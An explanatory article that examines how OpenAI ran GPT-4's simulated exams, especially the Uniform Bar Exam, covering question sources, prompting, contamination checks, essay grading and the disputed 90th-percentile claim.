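# GPT-4's simulated exams and the claim that it passed the bar

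## What OpenAI tested, and what it meant by a simulated exam

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, along with its results on a range of exams designed for humans. The result that drew the most attention was on the bar exam, which most American states require new lawyers to pass. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 "passes a simulated bar exam" with a score "around the top 10 ...", whereas its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored near the bottom 10%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published alongside the announcement, has almost the same wording in its abstract and gives the details.

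GPT-4 never sat a bar exam, and no bar examiner graded its answers. Fortune (2023) kept the word "simulated" in its story that day, as did Capelouto (2023) in *Here’s how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English*, for the news site Semafor. Many other accounts dropped it, and the claim became that GPT-4 had passed the bar. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported that the model "has passed the Uniform Bar Examination" and that it "took all sections of the July 2022 bar exam".

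OpenAI used "simulated exam" to mean running a model on past papers or practice exams and approximating the real scoring. A past paper is a set of questions from an earlier official sitting that the examiners have since released. A practice exam is a preparation test that a publisher or the examining body assembles from retired official questions or questions of its own. In an official sitting, by contrast, candidates take the exam on the set day, under supervision, and the body that awards the result grades it.

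OpenAI's collaborators tested GPT-4 on the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes and most US states use. The exam takes twelve hours over two days and is worth 400 points. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes its three parts in detail. The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) has 200 multiple-choice questions, worth 200 points, with one minute and 48 seconds for each. The Multistate Essay Examination (MEE) has six half-hour essays, worth 120 points. The Multistate Performance Test (MPT), worth 80 points, has two 90-minute practical drafting tasks, such as writing a legal memo, and includes all the law the candidate needs. A strong mark in one part can make up for a weak one in another. Each state sets its own pass mark, and these ranged from 260 to 273 when GPT-4 was tested.

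### Where the questions came from

In the announcement, OpenAI said it had bought "2022–2023 editions of practice exams", except for the olympiads and the free-response parts of the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, where it used the most recent public papers. (AP exams are college-level exams for American high-school students, graded from 1 to 5.) In Appendix A of the technical report, OpenAI describes a much more mixed collection.

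OpenAI used the real AP free-response questions from 2022, the 2020 semifinal paper of the USA Biology Olympiad, and the 2022 chemistry olympiad paper. For the essay on the SAT, the college admission test, it used two sample prompts the College Board published in 2015 and a practice prompt from 2016. It averaged the marks, but its table of results has no row for the SAT essay. The essay prompts for the GRE, the graduate admission test, came from a commercial preparation book. For Codeforces, a programming competition website, OpenAI used ten recent contests.

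The bar exam also combined a past paper with a practice exam. Katz and colleagues, who ran it for OpenAI, took the six essay questions and the two drafting tasks from the July 2022 sitting. Their 200 multiple-choice questions came from a practice exam sold by the NCBE, which uses official questions from earlier sittings in an order that no real candidate ever faced. The ABA Journal's statement that GPT-4 took all sections of the July 2022 exam is therefore wrong about the multiple-choice section, which carries half of the points.

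### How OpenAI ran the exams

For multiple-choice questions, the prompt (the text that the model receives) began with several solved questions from a similar exam, each with a good explanation and the correct letter. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. OpenAI's published example, an AP Art History prompt, has five solved questions. Students can study solved questions before an exam but can't consult them during it. After the solved questions came the new one, for which GPT-4 wrote an explanation and then gave a letter as its answer.

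In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found that prompts with worked examples produced significantly different MBE scores from bare questions. Martínez detected no difference from changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of words. Katz and colleagues gave the model no worked examples, so the published bar score did not benefit from them. The bar result therefore comes from a different method than OpenAI's other multiple-choice results, although they appear in the same table.

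For most multiple-choice sections, OpenAI obtained two exams. It used one to work out the details of its method and ran the other, the held-out exam, once for the reported score. This is sound practice, because repeatedly adjusting a method after seeing the score tends to inflate the score. OpenAI had no trial exam for the biology olympiad or for a set of self-assessment questions for physicians, so it used the settings it had worked out on AP Biology. It reran the AMC 10 and AMC 12, two high-school mathematics contests, after discovering a bug that had limited the length of the model's responses. It also found out afterwards that its code had extracted the chosen letter in different ways on different exams, but judged that this had made little difference. None of this looks like an attempt to get better scores, and the mathematics scores were still poor after the rerun.

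Human grading takes time, so OpenAI did no tuning on the written questions and collected one answer to each. On exams where the quality of the prose counts, such as AP English, the AP history exams and the GRE, one or two outside contractors experienced in grading such essays marked the answers. For these essays, the prompt included a high-scoring GRE essay to keep the model from replying too tersely. OpenAI does not mention whether the contractors knew that a machine had written the answers. Other written answers were graded only on technical content, using the official rubrics.

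OpenAI's reported results for GPT-4 also came from more than one version of the model. OpenAI ran the multiple-choice questions on a version from 1 March 2023 and the written questions on an unfinished version from 23 February. The biology olympiad result comes from a version from 16 December 2022. An AP grade based on both kinds of question therefore combines answers from two versions. OpenAI found that average multiple-choice accuracy was nearly the same before and after the last stage of training (73.7% and 74.0%), so mixing versions probably had little effect.

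OpenAI wrote under its table of results that in each case it had simulated "the conditions and scoring of the real exam". The scoring claim holds up reasonably well if "simulate" means "approximate", and the appendix itself refers to the best available approximations. The GRE conversion multiplies the share of correct answers by 40 and adds 130, so 82.5% correct on the quantitative section becomes a 163. For the SAT, OpenAI used a conversion chart from an official sample test, which it found on a preparation site. For the AP exams, it used a study site's calculators based on 2019–2020 scoring guidelines, although the written questions were from 2022. It then looked up percentiles (the share of test takers who scored lower) in published score distributions, but the appendix cites no such distribution for the bar exam.

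The part about conditions is much harder to defend. OpenAI describes no time limit and no supervision. It also gave the model help that human candidates do not get. It put solved questions at the top of the prompt and, for all written questions and the biology olympiad, described the diagrams in words. On Codeforces, the model had ten attempts at each problem. OpenAI reproduced only the questions and, roughly, the way marks turn into a grade.

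### The results, strong and weak

OpenAI published 34 rows of results, starting with the bar exam. The selection below includes the best and the worst. "GPT-4" here means the version that could also take images as input.

| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-4's percentile | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 / 400 | about 90th | 213 / 400 |
| LSAT (law-school admission) | 163 | about 88th | 149 |
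| GRE Verbal | 169 / 170 | about 99th | 154 / 170 |
| USA Biology Olympiad semifinal, 2020 | 87 / 150 | 99th–100th | 43 / 150 |
| AP Biology | 5 / 5 | 85th–100th | 4 / 5 |
| GRE Writing | 4 / 6 | about 54th | 4 / 6 |
| AP English Language | 2 / 5 | 14th–44th | 2 / 5 |
| AP English Literature | 2 / 5 | 8th–22nd | 2 / 5 |
| AMC 10 (mathematics) | 30 / 150 | 6th–12th | 36 / 150 |
| Codeforces rating | 392 | below 5th | 260 |
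| Leetcode, hard problems (programming) | 3 / 45 | none given | 0 / 45 |

The AP percentiles are ranges because many students share the same grade. For example, 15% of those who take AP Biology get a 5. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on any of the three writing exams in the table, as Capelouto pointed out the day after the launch. It did worse than GPT-3.5 on the AMC 10, getting 5 of the 25 questions right, about what random guessing among five options would yield.

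GPT-4 performed poorly on Codeforces, but its rating of 392 is low partly because of how OpenAI calculated it. OpenAI simulated entering each of ten contests repeatedly until the rating settled, then averaged the ratings. In roughly half of the simulations the model solved nothing, which set its rating for that contest at zero and pulled the average down. Its highest rating on a single contest was around 1300.

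### Had the model seen the questions before?

A language model learns from a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, where exam questions and their answers circulate freely. If a test question was in that text, which researchers call contamination, the model may be recalling the answer, so its score is a bad guide to how it would handle a new question. OpenAI looked for such questions and acknowledged that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam questions during training.

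1. Strip every space and symbol from the exam question and from the training data, leaving only letters and digits.
2. Pick three stretches of 50 characters at random from the question. If the question has fewer than 50 characters, use all of it.
3. Search the training data for each stretch. A single exact match marks the question as contaminated.
4. Work out the score again without the marked questions, and report the lower of the two scores.

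This catches copies but misses anything reworded. Suppose an exam included the question "Must Priya's heirs complete the sale of her orchard to Tom for $350,000 if she died before closing?" and the training data contained, with a full answer, "Must Anna's heirs complete the sale of her vineyard to Raj for $420,000 if she died before closing?" The legal problem is identical, but the search would find no match and OpenAI would count the exam question as clean. The exam question has only 78 letters and digits, so any stretch of 50 includes both "orchard" and "Tom", which don't appear in the training version.

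The search can also produce false positives. It checks the question and any accompanying passage but not the answer, so a reading passage that is on the internet can cause a question to be flagged even if the model never saw the question. This probably explains some of the highest figures. AP English Literature draws on published literature, and OpenAI found 92% of the exam contaminated, including all three essay questions. The essay questions were from 2022, while GPT-4's training data mostly ends in September 2021. The matches therefore came either from older text, such as the literary passages or standard instructions, or from the small amount of later data that OpenAI says it included. GPT-4 scored 2 out of 5 on the exam, so any prior exposure did not get it a high score.

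The LSAT result seems to be the clearest evidence against memorization. OpenAI marked 39% of the questions as contaminated, yet GPT-4 did better on the others. It scored 163 on the whole test, which is the published score, and 169 when OpenAI extrapolated from the clean questions alone. On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, GPT-4 did better on the contaminated questions, getting 76% of them right compared with 60% of the clean ones, but there were only ten clean questions. On most exams the difference was small, and GPT-4 did better on the clean questions about as often as it did worse, so OpenAI concluded that contamination had not distorted the overall results.

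That conclusion is reasonable for verbatim copies but weak for reworded ones, because the reworded questions that the search missed are counted in the "clean" group and may be raising its score. The clean LSAT questions may also have been easier.

OpenAI reported 0% contamination for the bar exam. The same row of its table lists 400 questions, but the UBE has 200 multiple-choice questions, six essays and two drafting tasks. Someone evidently entered the maximum score in the wrong column, since the UBE is scored out of 400 points and the row gives GPT-4's performance as 74.5%, which is 298 divided by 400. *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4*, a newsletter post, also gives 400 as the number of questions in the exam. The error does not make the 0% false, but it means that the table does not show how many bar questions OpenAI checked.

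### The dispute over contamination

The best-known objection came from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), they argued that OpenAI may have tested GPT-4 on its training data, and that human exams are poor tests of models anyway. Their evidence for the first claim came from Codeforces, where every problem has a date. Horace He had noticed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from different points in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September and failed all those from after 12 September, just when its training data was supposed to end. It could also produce a link to the contest a problem came from when given only the problem's title, even though it had no internet access.

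A break that sharp is hard to explain without memorization, because easy problems did not become harder in the second week of September. But the finding is only indirect evidence about the published exam scores, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged. They noted that OpenAI's own Codeforces score was unaffected because OpenAI had used recent contests, and that the score was accordingly dismal. For the other exams, they could not repeat the experiment because they knew of no clean way to sort the questions by date. They thought it unlikely that OpenAI had avoided contamination there, and called its search method "superficial and sloppy". They suggested that a better method would measure how close two questions are in meaning, although they admitted that nobody has an objective rule for how close is too close.

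OpenAI's answer is in its technical report, where it wrote that it had checked for contamination, that removing the matches changed little, and that "we believe the results to be representative". Some critics have got the record wrong on the bar exam. Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, wrote that OpenAI's documentation does not disclose whether it checked the bar exam for contamination, but both of the report's contamination tables include a row for the UBE. Narayanan and Kapoor erred in OpenAI's favour by supposing in a footnote that its collaborators had put together a new exam.

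Katz and colleagues later said they had worked with OpenAI to check each question they used for contamination. If so, the check covered all 208 items, and the 400 in the table is only a clerical error. But Katz and colleagues ran the bar exam for OpenAI themselves, and their statement relies on the same string search. OpenAI also did not check the much smaller dataset used in the last stage of training, when human feedback shapes the model's answers, though it thought contamination there was unlikely.

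The essays and drafting tasks have a better safeguard than the search, because candidates first saw them in July 2022, ten months after the bulk of GPT-4's training data ends. The multiple-choice questions are older official ones, and Katz and colleagues do not give the dates of the exams they come from. The practice exam is sold rather than free on the web, which makes exact copies in the training data less likely. But the search would have missed a reworded version in somebody's study notes, and outsiders cannot check for one because OpenAI has not released the training data.

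## How the simulated bar exam was scored, and whether it was a pass

Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito, Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo ran the bar exam for OpenAI and graded the answers. Gao and Arredondo worked at Casetext, a legal technology company that stood to gain from a high score. It had just launched an AI legal assistant, CoCounsel, and confirmed that it ran on GPT-4, according to LawSites' *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023). This is little reason to doubt the multiple-choice result, because a computer checked those answers against a key. It matters more for the essays and drafting tasks, which the team graded by judgement.

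Katz and Bommarito had begun in December 2022 by testing GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice section alone. For *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022), they bought a practice MBE from the NCBE and ran the model through it 107 times with different prompts and settings. The best combination got 50.3% of the questions right, about twice what guessing would yield but well below the 68% that the NCBE reported for students. Bommarito and Katz predicted that a language model might pass within 18 months, and GPT-4 did so in less than three months.

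### How the test differed from an official sitting

To test GPT-4, Katz and colleagues bought a newer practice MBE, which the NCBE described as its first to mimic a full-length exam. It has nearly equal numbers of questions from seven areas of law.

GPT-4 took the full multiple-choice section 18 times, and the team reported the average score. The team used two prompts, each at three temperatures, and ran each combination three times. Both prompts asked for the model's top three choices in order, and one also asked for a justification and a legal authority. Human candidates get one attempt per sitting, but averaging doesn't inflate GPT-4's score. The average depends less on luck than a single run does, and it is lower than the best run.

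The changes to the essay questions probably helped GPT-4 more. A bar essay question describes a situation and asks several things about it. In one July 2022 question, prosecutors have charged an alleged gang member with attempted murder, and the candidate must say how the court should rule on three objections to the prosecution's evidence. Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 the facts three times, each time with one objection reworded as a full question. They found that the model wrote more detailed answers this way. A human candidate gets all three at once and has half an hour to answer.

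The team chose this format after trying various prompts, settings and layouts, and the paper doesn't mention using separate essays for those trials. They may therefore have tuned their method on the same questions that counted towards the score, which OpenAI's held-out exams were meant to prevent.

In the MPT's drafting tasks, candidates receive a memo with instructions, a file of facts and a library of legal sources. Katz and colleagues moved the memo to the end of the prompt and included only one of its questions at a time. One task, about annulling a marriage, had four questions, so they ran the model four times. GPT-4 never had to plan and write the whole document at once, although organizing information is one of the skills the MPT tests.

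The team had expected the drafting tasks to be harder for GPT-4 than the essays. The library contains the law of an imaginary state, which may contradict real law, and candidates must rely on it alone. The team thought the model would bring in real cases and rules from its training, but it largely avoided doing so.

### How the marks became 297 points

GPT-4 got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right on average. It did best on contracts (88.1%) and worst on civil procedure (61.1%), and scored below the student average in constitutional law and torts.

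After each sitting, the NCBE converts the number of correct answers into a scaled score between about 40 and 200, adjusting for how hard that exam was compared with earlier ones. Nobody had sat this practice exam as an official MBE, so the 157 points that Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 can only be an estimate. They don't show how they calculated it, but their March 2023 preprint equates about 62% correct with 136 points and ChatGPT's 49.2% with 116, a rise of about 1.56 points for each percentage point. At the same rate, GPT-4's 75.7% adds about 21 points to the 136, which gives 157.

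Outsiders can check this only roughly, because examiners rarely release the data that link correct answers to scaled scores. Quimbee, a bar-preparation company, bases the conversion chart in its guide *Understanding Scoring on the Multistate Bar Examination* on figures California released for one February 2011 exam. Quimbee calls the chart a rough estimate and advises candidates to aim for 66% correct. If it takes 66% rather than 62% to reach about 135 points, GPT-4's multiple-choice score would be closer to 150 than 157.

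For the written parts, the team gave each answer a mark out of six and converted the average directly into points.

| Part | GPT-4's result | Conversion | GPT-4's points | ChatGPT's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBE | 75.7% correct | estimated scaled score | 157 / 200 | 116 |
| MEE | 4.2 / 6 | 4.2 ÷ 6 × 120 | 84 / 120 | 60 |
| MPT | 4.2 / 6 | 4.2 ÷ 6 × 80 | 56 / 80 | 37 |
| Total | | | 297 / 400 | 213 |

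The essay marks ranged from 5.0 for evidence to 3.5 for civil procedure. In the evidence essay, GPT-4 correctly listed all four conditions that expert testimony must meet under the federal rules, while ChatGPT missed one and discussed a rule that the question did not raise. GPT-4's worst answers contained plain errors of law. It was wrong about who should receive the assets of an invalid trust, answered a question about federal court jurisdiction incorrectly, and misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property rule that confuses many law students.

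OpenAI published a total of 298, while the preprint gives 297. A footnote in the preprint probably explains the difference: the 297 uses the average multiple-choice result, and the best combination of prompt and settings would give "298 or higher". OpenAI does not say which it used. The one-point difference does not affect whether GPT-4 passed.

### Martínez's replication of the multiple-choice score

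Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test with the same two prompts, adding two more temperature settings and running each combination five times instead of three. Over these 50 exams, GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the original figure. This is good evidence that Katz and colleagues neither miscounted nor got lucky. The repeat cannot rule out contamination, because a model that had seen the questions would do well on them both times.

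Martínez then tested how much the prompt mattered. Both original prompts said the model was taking the bar exam and showed it how to format its answer. With a prompt that only requested an answer to the question, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 70.9%, or about 150 scaled points. With the best of the original settings and several solved examples, it rose to 79.5%, or about 164. The two conditions differed in several ways, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap came from the examples.

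If the written points stay at 140, these results give totals of about 290 and 304. The published score of 297 is therefore neither the best GPT-4 could do nor the product of an unusually favourable prompt. But it depends on choices that have no equivalent for a human candidate, and the total varies by at least 14 points depending on those choices.

### The dispute over the written marks

Two members of the team, a tenured law professor and an attorney licensed in several states, graded the essays and drafting tasks. They compared GPT-4's answers with "good" answers that real candidates had written and state bar examiners had published.

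Martínez argued that this method could not produce a reliable mark. The Maryland examiners describe the good answers they published as neither average nor necessarily perfect, and do not say what marks those answers received. A grader who finds GPT-4's essay slightly worse than one of these answers therefore cannot tell whether it deserves a 5 or a 4. Official graders have guidelines for each question and a note from its drafters on the issues an answer should cover. They also receive training, and before they start they grade the same 30 essays blind to make sure they apply the same standard. Katz and colleagues report no rubric and no training in bar grading, and they knew whose answers they were grading.

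These are serious objections to the accuracy of the marks, but they do not show that the marks were too high. Martínez suspected that they were, partly because GPT-4 had improved much less on other writing exams, such as AP English. That comparison is weak evidence, since a bar essay rewards finding the legal issue and applying the right rule, which is a different skill from analysing a poem.

Katz and colleagues changed their account of the grading between the two versions of the paper. In the March 2023 preprint, they called the marks "preliminary" and said that peers who received "blinded samples" had independently given marks at least as high. In the 2024 journal version, they wrote that the two graders had "collaboratively assigned" the marks, debating each one and trying to be "somewhat conservative". This version has "selected samples" in place of "blinded samples" and omits the word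 "independently". In it, the team also acknowledged that it could not replicate the NCBE's grading process.

The later account is more candid, but it describes a weaker check. The two graders agreed on every mark together, so there is no record of how much their separate marks would have differed. The peers saw only selected answers, so they could not check the rest. The marks and the number of practice exams stayed the same, although the preprint had promised results from three exams. To their credit, the team put GPT-4's answers and the marks online, so a trained bar grader could still re-mark the answers.

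### How examiners scale real written marks

Even if the 4.2 was graded correctly, it might not be worth 140 points in a real sitting, because examiners scale the written marks to the MBE scores of candidates in the same jurisdiction. The Bar Examiner, the NCBE's magazine, compares this to ranking both sets of scores and giving the best written paper the value of the best MBE score, the second-best paper that of the second-best score, and so on.

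Albanese (2014), in *Scaling*, gives the formula. It uses the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average:

Scaled written score = MBE average + (raw written score − raw written average) ÷ raw written SD × MBE SD

In Albanese's example, the candidates in one jurisdiction average 139.2 on the MBE, with an SD of 15. Their raw written scores average 70, with an SD of 9. A candidate with a raw written score of 79 is one SD above the average, so the scaled written score is 139.2 + 15 = 154.2. The candidate's own MBE score does not affect the scaled written score, as the State Bar of California's *Scaling Explained* points out about that state's similar system. GPT-4's strong multiple-choice result would therefore not have raised its essay score.

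The scaled score for a 4.2 therefore depends on how the other candidates did. Suppose the candidates in Albanese's jurisdiction averaged 3.8 out of 6 on the written parts, with an SD of 0.6. GPT-4's 4.2 would then scale to about 149 points. If they averaged 4.4 instead, it would scale to about 134. The direct conversion gives 140 in both cases, so it could be too high or too low.

### Whether the score was a pass

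Only a state can award a pass, and none awarded one to GPT-4, but answers of this quality would very probably have earned one. The team's total of 297 is 24 points above the highest pass mark and 37 above the lowest. Katz and colleagues wrote that, because the multiple-choice result was so strong, GPT-4 would probably pass in some or all states even with much lower marks for its writing.

One test of the margin is how low the written marks would have to be for GPT-4 to fail. The table uses the team's direct conversion, first with their MBE score of 157 and then with the 150 that Martínez got with a bare prompt.

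| Pass mark | Written points needed with 157 on the MBE | Average mark needed | Average mark needed with 150 on the MBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 (Alabama, Minnesota and others) | 103 | 3.1 / 6 | 3.3 / 6 |
| 266 (New York, Illinois and others) | 109 | 3.3 / 6 | 3.5 / 6 |
| 270 (Texas, Massachusetts and others) | 113 | 3.4 / 6 | 3.6 / 6 |
| 273 (Arizona) | 116 | 3.5 / 6 | 3.7 / 6 |

GPT-4 scored 157 on the MBE, so the graders would have had to overrate its writing by about 0.7 marks out of six, on average, for it to fail in Arizona, and by about 1.1 for it to fail everywhere. Martínez doubted the marks but accepted that they would have to be wildly inaccurate for GPT-4 to have failed.

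The official scaling method leads to much the same conclusion. In the jurisdiction that Albanese describes, 116 points is about one and a half standard deviations below the average. If the written scores followed a bell curve, GPT-4 would miss even Arizona's pass mark only if its essays scored in about the bottom 6% of human candidates' essays.

The written answers still mattered. If GPT-4 had kept its 157 on the MBE but earned only ChatGPT's 97 points for writing, its total would have been 254, a failing score in every state that uses the exam.

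## Where the "top 10% of test takers" figure came from

The claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers means little unless the reader knows which test takers it was compared with. Passing only requires reaching a fixed mark, but a percentile depends on who else took the exam. According to Martínez, the median score in Illinois was about 282 in a July sitting and about 264 in a February one, so a candidate with 275 points would have been in the bottom half in July and the top half in February.

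### An undocumented figure

OpenAI did not say where the figure came from. Its technical report cites score distributions for several other exams but none for the bar exam. It cites none for the LSAT either, so the missing reference could be an oversight. But OpenAI wrote that its percentiles "were based on official score distributions", and the NCBE does not publish one for the UBE, while states usually release only pass rates. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), Martínez, Katz and Bommarito agree that this makes a percentile hard to work out.

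The figure appears in a footnote to the March 2023 preprint by Katz and colleagues. Using "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration", they put ChatGPT below the 10th percentile and GPT-4 "approaching the 90th percentile". They described the chart as "generally available online" but did not name the state or the year. OpenAI's table gives the same round numbers, about 10th for GPT-3.5 and about 90th for GPT-4, so OpenAI probably got them from Katz's team. Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI’s GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* states that Katz and colleagues reported no percentile and that OpenAI may have inferred one itself, but it does not account for this footnote.

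The claim also became slightly stronger. A score approaching the 90th percentile is just outside the top 10%. OpenAI wrote "around the top 10%" in the abstract of its report but "in the top 10%" in the body.

### The Illinois charts

Martínez became suspicious partly because the improvement was so large. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 scored 80 percentile points above GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, compared with 48 on the LSAT and 36 on GRE Verbal. He looked for charts that could have produced the 90th percentile and found that the best-known ones came from Illinois. Until it adopted the UBE in July 2019, Illinois had its own, similar bar exam and published percentile charts that UBE candidates used as a rough guide.

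In the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. GPT-4's 297 or 298 would be just below that, which fits the footnote's wording. Martínez inferred that this chart, or one like it, was the source of OpenAI's figure. Reuters supports him by describing the February 2019 exam as the benchmark that the original researchers had cited, but OpenAI has never documented the source. If he is right, the "test takers" in OpenAI's claim had not taken the Uniform Bar Exam.

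The bigger problem is that February candidates are an unusually weak group. Most people finish law school in the spring and take the exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Repeaters do much worse than first-timers. In February 2023, 35% of repeaters passed in Illinois, compared with 62% of first-timers. The overall pass rate was 43% that February, compared with 68% in July.

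On the latest July chart, from 2018, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile, or in about the top third. July candidates are the more natural comparison, since GPT-4's essay questions and drafting tasks came from the July 2022 exam.

### Estimating a percentile among first-time takers

Martínez argued that even the July chart overstates GPT-4's rank, because about 23% of July candidates nationally are repeaters. Anyone who fails and tries again is also counted more than once. He therefore estimated how GPT-4 would compare with first-time test takers. No chart exists for them, so he built a distribution from an average, a standard deviation (SD) and the assumption that scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

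1. **The average.** First-time takers average 143.8 on the MBE, according to the NCBE. Examiners scale the written scores to the MBE, so Martínez assumed the same average for the written half. The total is 143.8 + 143.8 = 287.6.
2. **The spread.** If you know what share of candidates fail, a normal curve tells you how many SDs the pass mark is below the average. Martínez used New York, which has the most candidates and a pass mark of 266, or 21.6 points below the average. His final result implies an SD of about 34, which corresponds to about 26% of first-timers failing. On a normal curve, 26% of scores are more than 0.635 SDs below the average, and 21.6 ÷ 0.635 = 34.
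3. **GPT-4's position.** Its 298 is 10.4 points above the average, and 10.4 ÷ 34 = 0.31 SDs.
4. **The percentile.** About 62% of a normal curve is below that point, so GPT-4 is at the 62nd percentile.

GPT-4 would have needed about 331 points to reach the 90th percentile of this group.

Martínez did the same for each half of the exam, taking the SD from the NCBE's published distribution of July MBE scores. His results imply an SD of about 18. GPT-4's 158 on the MBE is 14.2 points above average, at about the 79th percentile. Its 140 on the written parts is 3.8 points below average, at about the 42nd percentile. GPT-4's above-average total therefore came entirely from the multiple-choice questions.

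Martínez estimated that GPT-3.5 also did worse than OpenAI reported, scoring at about the 2nd percentile of first-time test takers rather than the 10th. GPT-4 still improved on it by about 60 percentile points, which he called impressive.

### Comparing GPT-4 with those who passed

The 90th percentile figure was relative to test takers, some of whom never become lawyers, but many people took it to mean that GPT-4 was better than most lawyers. Martínez therefore also compared GPT-4 with only the candidates who passed, by removing every total score below 270, the most common pass mark.

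On the same curve, about 30% of first-timers score below 270, and 62% score below GPT-4. So about 70% pass, and about 32% pass with a lower score than GPT-4. Dividing 32 by 70 puts GPT-4 at about the 45th percentile of those who pass.

Martínez gives the 45th percentile in his results section and table, but the 48th in his abstract and discussion. The arithmetic supports the 45th, and the 48th is probably left over from an earlier draft. His May 2023 abstract put GPT-4 at the 63rd percentile of first-timers and the 48th of those who passed, when he was estimating the standard deviation from Illinois data. A standard deviation of 31 instead of 34 produces exactly those percentiles.

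| Comparison group | Total | MBE | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois chart | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois chart | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers, estimated | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed, estimated | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row is easy to misread because removing everyone who failed lowers the percentile of any score. An average first-time test taker would be at only about the 28th percentile of those who passed, well below GPT-4's 45th.

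The 15th percentile for writing is probably a little too low. To get it, Martínez removed all written scores below 135, half the passing score of 270, which assumes that nobody passes with a lower written score. But someone with 130 on the written parts and 150 on the MBE passes with 280. Martínez acknowledged that the assumption was implausible and argued that the errors in the two halves would balance out, but they don't quite. If the two scores correlate at 0.8, which roughly fits his own SDs, GPT-4's writing would be at about the 18th percentile of those who passed, while its MBE percentile would barely change.

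A bar candidate also gains almost nothing by scoring far above the pass mark, whereas a higher LSAT score helps an applicant get into a better law school. This is a reason to take any percentile on the bar exam less seriously than one on the LSAT. Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, reports Martínez's comparison with a military fitness test, where someone who needs to run a mile in seven minutes may not train to run it faster, even if they could.

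### How well the assumptions hold up

Martínez's estimate for first-timers depends on several assumptions, but most of them make little difference.

The July chart is based on real scores and assumes no particular distribution, so it provides a check on the normal curve. Repeaters average 16 points less than first-timers on the MBE. Including them lowers the July average to about 140 on the MBE, or 280 in total, close to the Illinois median of 282. GPT-4's score falls at the 70th percentile of July takers on a normal curve with that average and a standard deviation of 34, and at the 68th on the chart.

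Using New York's pass rate makes little difference to GPT-4's percentile, although it seems riskier because Martínez combined it with a national average, and New York's candidates may be better or worse than the country's. The total score is the sum of two halves that each have an SD of about 18, so its SD would be about 25 if the two scores were uncorrelated and 36 if they were perfectly correlated. Across that range, GPT-4 stays between the 61st and 66th percentiles. For it to reach the 90th, the SD would have to be about 8, and then almost nobody would fail in New York.

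An error in the average would matter more. If first-time test takers' true average were five points above or below 287.6, GPT-4's percentile would change by five or six.

For the separate halves, Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores are as spread out as those of all July takers. They are probably a little less spread out, because they exclude the low-scoring repeaters. A standard deviation of 17 instead of 18 would move the MBE result from the 79th percentile to about the 80th and the written result from the 42nd to about the 41st.

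He also assumed that GPT-4's reported score was right, although he disputed how the team had graded the essays. He estimated that if the written score were nine points too high, GPT-4's writing would fall to the 24th percentile of first-timers and below the 5th percentile of those who passed. On the same curve, its total score would drop to about the 52nd percentile of first-timers.

The prompt also affects the percentile. When Martínez used a bare prompt, GPT-4 scored about 150 on the MBE, which was at the 64th percentile of first-timers. With solved examples, it scored 164, at the 87th. Adding the 140 written points puts the total somewhere between the 53rd and 69th percentiles, so no version of the test that he ran comes close to the 90th overall.

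### The replies

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile and considered it conservative. They said they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic. The pandemic may have set law students back, they said, so GPT-4 might rank higher among more recent candidates.

Neither point resolves the objection about February candidates. The July chart Martínez used is from 2018, so it also predates the pandemic, and GPT-4 still ranks 22 percentile points lower on it. Higher essay marks would help, but not enough. On the normal curve for all July takers, GPT-4 would need about 324 points to reach the 90th percentile. Because it scored 158 on the MBE, its writing would have to average about 5.0 out of six, the mark the team gave GPT-4's single best essay.

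The two researchers also promised to "correct points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version of their paper. In that version, published in 2024, Katz and colleagues kept the score of 297 and the conclusion that GPT-4 had passed. They listed Martínez's paper among their references, but in the main text they neither defended nor withdrew the 90th percentile figure. The percentile had never been central to their argument, which was about the pass mark, whereas OpenAI had put it in its abstract and on its website.

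OpenAI has not defended the figure publicly. It did not immediately respond to Reuters in 2023 or to Fast Company Middle East in 2024, and it declined to comment for Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* (2024). As of late 2026, it has apparently neither published a correction nor named the chart.

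## How the result was reported, and what a pass says about legal work

People use "passing the bar" in three senses. The narrowest is scoring above the pass mark on bar exam questions, which GPT-4 very probably did. More often, it means passing an official sitting of the exam, which GPT-4 never took. It can also mean becoming a lawyer, which requires a state to admit the candidate to practise. States usually require a law degree and a character review as well as the bar exam, and most also require a separate ethics exam.

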